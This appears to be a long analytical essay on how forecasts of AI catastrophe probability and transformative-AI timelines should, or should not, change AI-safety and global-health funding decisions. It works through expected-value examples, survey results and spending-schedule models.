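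People also change their minds for reasons that the scored questions may miss. Between the main *Conditional Trees* survey in July 2023 and a follow-up in early 2024, one superforecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 1 to 4.2 per cent, and another's rose from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues think the cause may have been events in those months or the effort of thinking through detailed scenarios.

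### Moving beliefs and moving grants

McCaslin and colleagues expect high-scoring questions to be more useful for future decisions. But a score that measures only beliefs can't show whether an answer would change a grant.

Suppose a funder has $100 million and must give it all to either an AI safety group or a malaria charity. The safety group would do 1 unit of good for each percentage point of probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and the charity would do 5 units whatever happens with AI. The switching point is therefore 5 per cent, above which the safety group is the better choice.

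If the funder's estimate is 20 per cent, and an answer is equally likely to raise it to 30 or lower it to 10, the question scores 6.5 per cent. That is higher than any question scored in the *Conditional Trees* survey of superforecasters. But the funder would choose the safety group at 10, 20 or 30 per cent, so the answer has no value for this decision.

Now suppose the funder's estimate is 4 per cent, and an answer is equally likely to raise it to 6 or lower it to 2. This question scores only 3.2 per cent. Without the answer, the funder gives to the charity and does 5 units of good. With it, the funder switches to the safety group if the estimate rises, doing 6 units, and otherwise still does 5. The average with the answer is 5.5 units, so the funder should be willing to give up as much as $9.1 million for it.

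The information score does match decision value, as it does for Kelly's gambler, when a funder splits a budget with logarithmic returns between a project that helps only if U happens and one that helps only if it doesn't. Even then, the funder should use the score without dividing it by H(U), because the divided score can be high even when there was little uncertainty to remove.

| | From 20% to 30% or 10% | From 4% to 6% or 2% |
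|---|---|---|
| Information score | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| Most to pay if the funder makes one grant | $0 | $9.1M |
| Most to pay if the funder splits the budget | $3.2M | $0.5M |

The score can also rank questions wrongly for a single funder. Suppose the funder whose estimate is 4 per cent could ask a different question, which has a one in five chance of lowering the estimate to 0.1 per cent and would otherwise raise it to just under 5 per cent. This question scores 4.8 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for the earlier one, but it is worth nothing to the funder because neither answer would move the estimate past the switching point.

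A question can also score zero and still matter a great deal to a grantmaker. In 2023, FRI asked whether the American government would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before release. The median forecast was 80 per cent in the concerned group and 10 per cent among the sceptics. The question's median score was zero in both groups, because the answer wouldn't change the typical participant's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

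But such a law would create a lot of work for people who test AI models. Suppose that training more testers does 8 units of good if the law passes and 2 if it doesn't, while another grant does 5 units either way. Training testers is the better choice if the law has more than a 50 per cent chance of passing, so a funder who thinks the chance is 80 per cent would train testers, and one who thinks it is 10 per cent would choose the other grant. A funder who used FRI's scores to decide what to investigate would have discarded this question.

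The value of discrimination has the same weakness. Blake and Yael could close most of their gap without either changing a grant, or agree on every grant while staying 20 points apart. One of FRI's sceptics thought a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance, since both were "too damn high". For that person, the switching point for acting on AI risk is below 1 per cent, so an answer that moved their estimate from 1 to 25 per cent wouldn't change the policy they favour.

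Both scores also need an exact probability for every event, and people may not have good ones. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the main problem in AI risk is ignorance, for which probability isn't always the best tool. It gives the example of a die that definitely has a star on one side and may have stars on up to three others, so the chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six.

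A range may be precise enough for a decision. If a bet on the star costs $1 and pays $10, it is worth taking anywhere in that range, because the switching point is one in ten. If the bet costs $4, the decision depends on how many stars there are. So a funder who can give only a range for the probability of catastrophe can still tell whether the range includes the switching point, though FRI's scores would require a single number.

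### What a study would have to ask funders

To measure decision value, researchers would have to start with a choice a funder actually faces. They would need to know how much money is involved, when the funder must commit it, which grants are possible and which one the funder would make today. For each forecasting question, they would then ask how likely each answer is and which grant the funder would make after hearing it.

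They would also have to ask how much better the new grant would be. For example, a funder might see a 25 per cent chance that an answer would make them switch, and expect the new plan to be worth 20 per cent more than the current one if they did. The answer would then add 0.25 × 20 = 5 per cent to the expected value of the money. With a $100 million budget, it would be worth paying up to about $4.8 million for the answer. If the answer would come after the funder had to commit the money, they would also have to subtract the value lost by waiting.

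Funders might be wrong about what they would do, just as forecasters might be wrong about how much they would change their forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether forecasters update as they expected, starting in 2030, when the first answers come in. A study of grants could get results sooner by using questions that resolve within a few months. Researchers could record what each funder plans to do for either answer, then compare those plans with the grants it makes.

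Neither FRI study asked participants which grants they would make after each answer, and no published study appears to have asked AI safety funders. FRI describes a longer process in which researchers would also ask forecasters which policies would reduce risk and at what cost, then ask policymakers whether the results were useful. The *Conditional Trees* study covered the first stage, finding good questions. Coefficient Giving paid for both FRI studies, so its grantmakers would be obvious people to ask next.

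The first round of such a study could be quick. A grantmaker could go through 75 questions and say whether any answer to each would change a grant planned for this year, in the time that FRI's superforecasters spent on quick forecasts for that many questions. The grantmaker should also consider some combinations of answers. Seven of the superforecasters considered four of the top questions together and judged that extinction would be about 11 times as likely as they currently thought if all four worrying events happened, and about a third as likely if none did.

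## The probability of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's concerned group put the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and its sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. This gap should change what some funders do, but not what others do.

### Inside an AI safety budget

A funder who has already set aside $100 million for AI safety can mostly ignore the gap between estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because a change in that probability scales the value of every grant by the same factor. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent. In the forum post *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, one of his readers was unsure whether the increase changed any of his recommendations.

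People who disagree about the total risk often also disagree about its cause. Suppose Gita puts the risk at 20 per cent, with 15 points from AI systems escaping human control and 5 from people misusing AI to build weapons. Hal puts it at 2 per cent, with half a point from loss of control and 1.5 from misuse. Each can fund either alignment research or safeguards against misuse, and either grant would cut the risk it targets by the same fraction. Gita would fund alignment research and Hal would fund safeguards. Persuading Hal that the total is 20 per cent wouldn't change his choice if he kept the same proportions, because he would then attribute 15 of the 20 points to misuse.

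*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar divide in a survey of 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. Their answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People in the "tool" cluster tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People in the "agent" cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Someone who believes we can always turn off a misbehaving AI has little reason to fund research on controlling AI, but could still fund defences against people who misuse it.

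The survey also suggests that people can disagree about the size of the risk and still agree that it deserves work. Of the experts, 43 per cent thought people overstate catastrophic risks, but 77 per cent thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Field suspects that scepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15 per cent thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, so the knowledge may not have caused the worry. Reading a short passage about AI risk barely changed anyone's views. The sample included only about ten safety researchers,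 most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey. A funder considering courses to win over sceptical researchers should run a trial first.

### Which dangers experts rank highest

Gita and Hal might hope that a ranking of the dangers would settle their choice. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

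For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, then assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The threshold for catastrophic harm, for instance more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, was far below extinction.

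| Five most severe risks | Chance of catastrophic harm, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

*Average estimates from Saeri and colleagues. The order follows average severity across all five levels of harm.*

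The order within the top five means little, because the first three risks tie at 3.49 out of 5 and the margins of error overlap. The ranking also doesn't settle Gita and Hal's choice, because "dangerous capabilities" includes both of the causes they disagree about. It covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misaligned AI or an accident.

The experts agreed most about extremes, such as who is highly vulnerable and who is mainly responsible for acting. They disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical record to guide an estimate. When they chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, only 27 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

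The ranking shows which risks the experts consider most dangerous, but they didn't assess which safeguards would work or what they would cost, a limit Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The two scenarios give some indication, since safeguards more than halved the estimated risk from competitive dynamics but not the risk from dangerous capabilities. However, the study described the safeguards only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. A funder could use the ranking to decide where to look for projects, but would still have to estimate what each project would achieve.

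### Between AI safety and global health

The overall probability of catastrophe matters more to a funder that also supports other causes, such as Coefficient Giving. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, Coefficient Giving contributed $100 million that year to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar.

Suppose $1 billion of AI safety grants would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 per cent of its size, for example from 20 per cent to 19.8. The 1 per cent is an invented figure. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today. Then

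cost per expected life saved = money spent / (probability × fraction cut × lives at stake)

At a probability of 20 per cent, the grants save 0.2 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 16 million lives on average, at about $62 each. At 0.12 per cent, they save 96,000 lives at about $10,400 each. If a charity saves a life for $5,000, the grants match it at a probability of 0.25 per cent.

The current estimates in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025), which are averages for grants made between 2022 and 2024, give slightly different switching points.

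| Programme | Cost per life saved | Switching point |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 0.36% |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $4,000 | 0.31% |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccines | $4,500 | 0.28% |
| Nets to prevent malaria | $5,500 | 0.23% |

On these figures, the concerned group should give the billion to AI safety and the sceptics should give it to any of the four programmes, so the dispute affects where this funder's money should go. But the sceptics' case is weaker than it looks, because $1 billion is more than twice what GiveWell directed in 2025, and the cheapest opportunities might run out. If the cost of saving a life rose to $10,000, the switching point would fall to 0.125 per cent, almost exactly the sceptics' estimate.

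Wrongly choosing AI safety would also be a much smaller mistake than wrongly choosing the charity. At $4,000 a life, the charity would save 250,000 people. If the sceptics are right, AI safety would save 154,000 fewer than that. If the concerned group is right, it would save an expected 16 million. A funder who sees more than a 1 per cent chance that the concerned group is right should therefore choose AI safety. A funder who thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right should pay at most about $9.5 million of the $1 billion to find out which one is.

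The definition of catastrophe matters as much as the probability. At the Delphi study's probability of 21.5 per cent, each expected life saved would cost about $465,000 if the catastrophe killed exactly a million people. Even for extinction, the calculation probably understates the cost per life saved, because many people alive today will die of other causes before 2100.

### How much a billion dollars can change

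The answer also depends on the assumed 1 per cent cut. The table below compares AI safety with a charity that saves a life for $4,000.

| $1 billion cuts the risk by | Switching point | Best choice at 0.12% | Best choice at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of its size | 0.03% | AI safety | AI safety |
| 1% of its size | 0.31% | Charity | AI safety |
| 0.1% of its size | 3.1% | Charity | AI safety |
| 0.01% of its size | 31% | Charity | Charity |

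In the top and bottom rows, both groups make the same choice, so their disagreement about probability doesn't affect where the money goes. Disagreement about tractability can even lead the person who is less worried about AI to fund AI safety while the more worried person gives to the charity. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent and thinks the money would cut it by 1 per cent of its size would expect to save lives through AI safety for $1,250 each. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent but expects a cut of only 0.01 per cent of its size would expect to pay $6,250 per life, and so should choose the charity.

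A higher probability of catastrophe doesn't necessarily mean that the same spending would reduce it by more. People may think catastrophe is likely because they think it is hard to prevent. If $1 billion would lower the probability by a hundredth of a percentage point whether it started at 1 per cent or 50, AI safety would cost $1,250 per life saved in both cases.

The same problem affects comparisons between existential risks. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe would make AI the most important existential risk, since nuclear war, pandemics and other threats each seem less likely. But if a catastrophic pandemic were half as likely as an AI catastrophe, and the same money could cut its risk by three times as large a fraction, the next billion would be better spent on preventing pandemics.

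Values can change the answer by at least as much. The calculation so far leaves out the people who would never be born if everyone died. If funding AI safety cuts the risk by 1 per cent, a sceptic who puts that risk at 0.12 per cent would switch to AI safety after counting about 13 billion future people, roughly a century of births at today's rate, equally with those alive now. If a trillion future people count, AI safety is the better choice at any risk above 0.0025 per cent, so both groups should fund it. A donor who counts years of life instead of lives would lean a little more towards the charity, because malaria mostly kills children under five.

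For a funder who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent and counts only people alive today, either that probability or the assumed 1 per cent cut in risk would have to be 64 times too high before the charity became the better choice. Researchers have surveyed experts many times about the probability, but no survey or experiment supports the 1 per cent figure. Evidence about what earlier safety grants achieved would probably help this funder more than another survey about the risk.

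### Whether to use these probabilities at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they look for something that could justify an estimate to a sceptic. Insurers can use records of past accidents, but human extinction by AI has no close precedent. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that counting deaths from today's AI wouldn't help, because they are few and involve different technology from the systems people fear. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and how governments will respond to it.

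That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. If AI safety work cut that last figure by a relative 1 per cent, it would cost about $3,300 per life saved, nearly the same as GiveWell's cheapest programme.

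A good track record can't show whose estimate to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never reports less than 1 per cent. On a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. This matters for the choice between AI safety and GiveWell's charities, which switches when the probability of catastrophe is about 0.3 per cent. A forecaster who rounds small risks up to 1 per cent could change the decision, and no one could detect the habit from the forecaster's track record.

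Comparing many causes makes such errors more damaging. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies the "optimizer's curse", the tendency for the top-ranked option to be overestimated. For example, a funder might compare a charity that reliably does 4 units of good per dollar with ten speculative projects that each actually do 1. If every estimate for a speculative project is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, at least one project will almost certainly appear to do 10 units, and a funder who trusts the ranking will choose it over the charity. The remedy is to lower uncertain estimates before comparing them, though the funder still has to judge by how much.

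Another response is to report ignorance separately. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe. He shows that two groups who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 and 25 per cent could both give the evidence for it a weight of only 0.05 per cent. The sceptics would give the evidence against it a weight of about 50 per cent, while the concerned group would give it 0.15 per cent and attribute nearly all the rest to ignorance. Knowing this would help the two groups understand each other. But on either view, the probability of catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.05 per cent to at least 50 per cent, and a funder would still have to decide what to fund.

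Choosing between causes implies a judgement about probability, even if the funder never writes one down. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible and gives $1 billion to a charity that saves a life for every $4,000 is acting as if the same amount spent on AI safety grants would cut the chance of everyone dying by less than 1 in 32,000. *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)* (Chappell, 2024) argues that rough estimates are better than none, and that people who refuse to make them are often counting somebody's interests as zero without saying so.

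This reply works well for private donors, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help them. Their objection concerns governments, which have to justify restrictions to the people harmed by them. A ban on releasing open AI models, for example, would hurt companies that could reasonably reject the forecast behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers asked whether policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. A government that considers only policies that pass the negligible-risk test will reject some that would do more good than harm if the risk were 5 per cent, so it is still acting as if the risk were low.

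## When transformative AI will arrive

The arrival date of transformative AI can easily change the ranking of AI safety grants, unlike the overall probability of catastrophe. A project that produces results in 2032 is worth little if the AI it was meant to make safe arrives in 2028. The date may also affect how quickly a funder should spend.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, meaning one so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The main evidence is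 METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is doing some of the work. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI contributing that much was under 4 per cent in even the most aggressive of the group's models.

A large expert panel gives much later dates. In April and May, panellists for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) predicted when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a highly skilled professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and gave a 25 per cent chance of it by 2039. The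 superforecasters' median was 2047.

Different definitions explain part of the gap, since an AI that can run a research laboratory may not yet be able to do every desk job, and a panel may take years to agree that it can. But they don't explain all of it, because the experts' figures imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, while the AI Futures group gives at least a 35 per cent chance of something similar by the end of next year.

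Recent evidence favours forecasters who expected faster progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters did worst of the groups compared over 18 months, and that experts also underestimated progress. The panel made the same mistake. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. These errors are a reason to make the panel's dates earlier, but they don't show by how much.

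### How fast to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, October 2022) is the most detailed attempt to turn a forecast into a budget. It imagines a single funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism movement had set aside for AI risk, which it estimates at about $4 billion. Each year the funder can pay for research into making AI safe, pay for influence over the people who build it, or leave the money invested.

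Unspent money grows by 20 per cent a year at first and 8.5 per cent later. Doubling what the funder spends on research in a year produces only 1.23 times as much research, and doubling spending on influence produces 1.15 times as much influence. Influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years, and competition eventually makes it 50 times as expensive as it was in 2015.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

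U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives in year t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The last term allows for other disasters that would make the work useless. Cook and Corlouer set d at 2 per cent, so a success in 2100 counts for about a fifth as much as one today.

| Average share of capital to spend each year, 2022–2030 | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
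|---|---|---|---|
| Success is easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

*Approximate figures from Cook and Corlouer, who give more than one number for two of the hard cases.*

The movement was then spending at most 3 per cent of its capital a year, so every cell in the table implied spending more. The date AGI arrives matters most when success is hard. A funder that starts on the flat, early part of the curve gains little from spending a bit more now. If AGI is decades away, the funder should save until it can afford to reach the steep part, but it has no time to do that if AGI is due in 2030.

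A funder that spent exactly what its investments earned, keeping its capital constant, usually came within 5 to 15 per cent of the best schedule's result without forecasting AGI. With returns of 20 per cent, even this rule meant spending several times faster than the movement did.

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". One input, the movement's estimated $32.3 billion, was soon out of date because more than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. The model assumes that saved money grows steadily and has no term for a sudden large loss.

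Cook and Corlouer think the biggest omission from their model is research by people the funder doesn't pay. If others will do a lot of it, the funder's own schedule matters less. They also assume that spending can't delay AGI, which wouldn't suit anyone funding a campaign to pause it. A commenter on the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the 2 per cent discount rate was far too high. If so, the model's recommended spending is too fast.

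### What a better forecast was worth

Two months later, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) used the same model to estimate how much a funder would gain by correcting its timelines. Cook compared a short view, with a median of 2027, and a medium view taken from Metaculus, with a median of 2039. The gain is the increase in the discounted chance of success when a funder revises its timelines and adjusts its spending plan to match.

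In Cook's summary, the gain is 40 per cent for a funder who moves from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones, and 20 per cent for a funder who moves the other way. The captions to his graphs give 20 and 35 per cent for the same model. For a second model, in which the resource is the community's capacity to do useful work, they give 18 and 45 per cent. The summary also describes wrongly being confident in medium timelines as the worse mistake, but the analysis describes wrongly being confident in short timelines as worse.

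On any of these figures, switching completely to the correct view was worth a lot. But few people go from near certainty in one view to near certainty in another. Cook found little or no gain when a funder's credence in the short view moved by less than 10 percentage points. Even moving from 40 to 60 per cent gained very little, because spending plans close to the best one do almost as well.

Under both views, the movement should also have been spending more than it was, so a donor deciding in December 2022 whether to push for faster spending didn't need to know which view was right. The dispute did matter to someone setting the exact rate, but Cook estimated that the largest gains from a better forecast were only about as big as the gain from adopting the best spending schedule for their existing forecast.

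Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, had reached much lower rates with a simpler model, in which a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. With a median date of 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3 per cent a year. If the median is a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1 per cent a year. If it is ten years away, the rate is 5 per cent a year for the first decade, the highest in any case.

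The difference arises mainly because Dickens's funder wants some money left to spend on good things once safe AGI exists, while Cook and Corlouer's cares only about making AGI go well. In an earlier draft of Dickens's model, the funder also placed no value on leftover money and spent much faster, sometimes using up the whole budget at once. One reader objected that if AGI goes well, the future will be so valuable that a donor's remaining savings will hardly count. Dickens replied that he had no settled view of that future, and that he had chosen the new version because it made his conclusion harder to dismiss by showing that even a funder who wants to keep some money should spend faster if AGI is near.

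Two people with the same timelines could disagree about whether to spend 5 or 30 per cent a year because one expects money to be useful after AGI and the other doesn't. Cook has since guessed that money most likely won't be useful then, which favours giving faster. Dickens also thought it more likely than not that funders focused on the long-term future were spending too slowly.

### Spending since 2022

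These models are out of date because forecasts have since shortened. The AI Futures group now expects its superhuman researcher close to 2027, the median of the view Cook called short. The Metaculus median had fallen from 2039 to 2033 by early this year, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo also moved his median for fully automated coding this year, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

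Spending has risen as well. Three per cent of $4 billion is $120 million, and the largest AI safety funders together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Whether that is a fast rate depends on the field's total capital, since it is 35 per cent of $5.3 billion but only 5 per cent of $37 billion. A windfall can therefore push the spending rate below the model's minimum even if no one spends less. The charitable money connected with Anthropic's flotation was worth about $144 billion in late November. If 15 per cent of that went to AI safety, the share Cook and Corlouer assumed for the movement's money in 2022, it would add nearly $22 billion, and spending 5 per cent of the addition would take more than $1 billion a year.

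The argument about saving has therefore started again. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, thinks donors should fund the opportunities available now, perhaps with hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and also prepare to give much more during an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes him as saying that the best use of money now will often be to help donors give more, and more effectively, when that happens.

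Critics in the same August 2026 exchange replied that donors could easily find more to fund than that. They put spending on the 2026 American election at $20 billion and thought it very valuable to have wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion. They also wanted donors to spend while people still have some power over events. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) similarly argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't, because candidates and officials are forming their positions on AI now.

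The best argument for saving is that donors may soon be able to pay for thousands of AI systems that do safety research as well as people and stay under control. The shortage of trained staff that now limits spending would then disappear. The argument fails if donors can buy this research for only a few weeks, if companies keep the best systems for themselves, or if nobody can trust the research. It also depends on donors knowing what to pay for, and *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* includes the reply that they learn this mainly from the results of earlier spending.

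*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, a model published this year, bases its case for giving now partly on the expectation that other donors will grow richer and give more. If they do, a small donor who waits until 2028 will be competing with many others, including Anthropic's shareholders, to fund the best projects. Small donors therefore have a stronger case for giving now than the field as a whole does, whatever either believes about when transformative AI will arrive.

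### Whether the date matters for choosing work

Cook found that accurate timelines were worth more for capacity than for money, which suggests that they matter more to people choosing careers than to donors deciding how fast to spend. But many people in the field think timelines get too much attention even in career decisions.

One alignment researcher argues that the arrival date hardly matters for choosing what to study. Developers would need about 18 months to build, test and deploy the best alignment idea available. If AI takes off later than that, researchers should be looking for better ideas, whether they have ten years or a hundred. By the same argument, recruiting is worthwhile if takeoff is more than about five years away, because a talented beginner needs that long to become useful.

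One objection is that the 18 months aren't fixed. Someone who expects AI very soon could pay engineers to shorten them, which might be a waste if AI is far off. Another is that the date affects what kind of AI is likely to arrive. The longer AI takes, the more likely it is to have a new design, and methods for reading the inner workings of today's language models may fail on that design. The researcher replied that people should then forecast the design directly. That is good advice for forecasters, but a funder who has only a forecast of the date still learns something from it about which research will last.

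By its own standard, the argument no longer supports ignoring timelines. A researcher could reasonably ignore a dispute over whether AI would come in 10 years or 30, because both dates were more than 18 months away. Current forecasts fall on both sides of that threshold. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would arrive within the 18 months, and AGI in 2050 would arrive long after them.

Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, argues more broadly that anyone whose plans change with every forecast has probably chosen a fragile plan. She leads PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbying for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. She describes people who drop projects that would peak in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. In her view, they forget that a project can do good before it is finished and that AI may arrive later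 than the median forecast.

The replies named choices that do depend on the date:

- If the most important decisions about AI come before January 2029, the current American administration will make them. A person planning to specialise in influencing one party should then lean towards the Republicans.
- If they come within a few years, the people who make them may remember what campaigners said in 2025, which makes public communication more valuable compared with research.
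- A student has to decide whether postgraduate training is worth being out of action for several years.
- Even a campaign for a pause has to decide how quickly to spend its money and people, and what to prepare before a frightening accident makes the public pay attention.

Elmore accepted that career planning is one of the better reasons to think about timelines. Some people who do use timelines also supported her complaint. Neel Nanda wrote that it matters whether AI is 2, 5 or 20 years away, or much further, but that finer distinctions often don't matter. Benjamin Todd thought forecast timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reconsider their plans, but that nobody should change plans from month to month.

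Elmore's test works well for someone who has already chosen a cause. She would campaign for a pause under any arrival date she thinks plausible, so the dispute over dates doesn't affect what she does. A foundation comparing her campaign with a doctoral programme and an emergency plan for next year can't assume the same, because it is still considering options she has ruled out.

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, made a similar argument in 2022, writing that the right actions are "mostly insensitive to timeline variations". *AGI Timelines in Governance* argues in reply that differences of more than a couple of years do change which actions are right, and gives a probability for each of its judgments about which strategies suit which dates. Another objection to Brundage is that two funders with different timelines can agree that a project is worth doing and still differ by millions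 of dollars over how much to offer. If an expensive safeguard is useful only when AGI comes within ten years, a funder who thinks this twice as likely as another does should be willing to pay twice as much for it.

### Where a person's work would count most

Even people who agree about the probabilities should not always plan for the most likely date. They should weigh each date by its probability multiplied by how much good they could do if it were correct. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls the second factor "leverage" and estimates part of it for cases where AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045.

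People often say that work on scenarios where transformative AI arrives early has more leverage, because the risk is higher and fewer people are working on them. Forethought adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it protects would be good. Two of its researchers, Mia and Will, estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future, assuming AI doesn't take over, by multiplying four probabilities.

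| Chance that humanity | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Avoids other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Gives power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Reflects well and reaches fair compromises | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| All four | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

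*Each probability assumes that the rows above it went well.*

By Mia's estimates, the future is therefore worth 29 per cent more if transformative AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, and by Will's, 54 per cent more. Forethought rounds this to 30 to 50 per cent. The estimates are lower for very early AI mainly because a small group is more likely to seize power, and for very late AI because authoritarian governments, above all China's, are more likely to control it. Forethought calculates that the future is worth 58 to 93 per cent more if AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2045. However, it uses 0.14 as the product of Mia's four probabilities for 2045, when they multiply to 0.157. Correcting this would lower the top of the range to about 75 per cent.

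Mia and Will call several of their numbers "illegible guesses" and say that on another day they might have rated the early date highest. They care more about the method than the numbers. Assuming transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 2027 and 2035, the method favours planning for 2027 if someone could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30 to 50 per cent more in that case.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well pass this test, because on a short timeline the field will lack skilled people and have no time to train more. Funders probably don't pass it, since nobody could spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, whereas by 2035 the money could build new organisations or pay for AI researchers.

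Suppose transformative AI will arrive in either 2027 or 2035, and the future is worth 40 per cent more if it arrives in 2035. A researcher must choose which date to prepare for, and her work helps only if AI arrives on that date. It would cut the risk of takeover by 2 units if the date is 2027, or by 1 unit if it is 2035. If p is her credence in 2027, preparing for 2027 is worth 2p and preparing for 2035 is worth 1.4 × (1 − p), so she should prepare for 2027 if p is above 41 per cent. A funder who faces the same choice, but could cut the risk by 1 unit for 2027 or 1.5 units for 2035, should prepare for 2027 only if p is above 68 per cent. If both give 2027 a 50 per cent chance, the researcher should prepare for 2027 and the funder for 2035.

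Whether Mia or Will is right about the future makes little difference to the researcher's choice. Using 1.29 or 1.54 instead of 1.4 only moves her switching point to 39 or 44 per cent. Her guess about how much more she could achieve early has a much larger effect. If she could achieve 1 unit on either date, the switching point would be 58 per cent, so at 50 per cent she should prepare for 2035.

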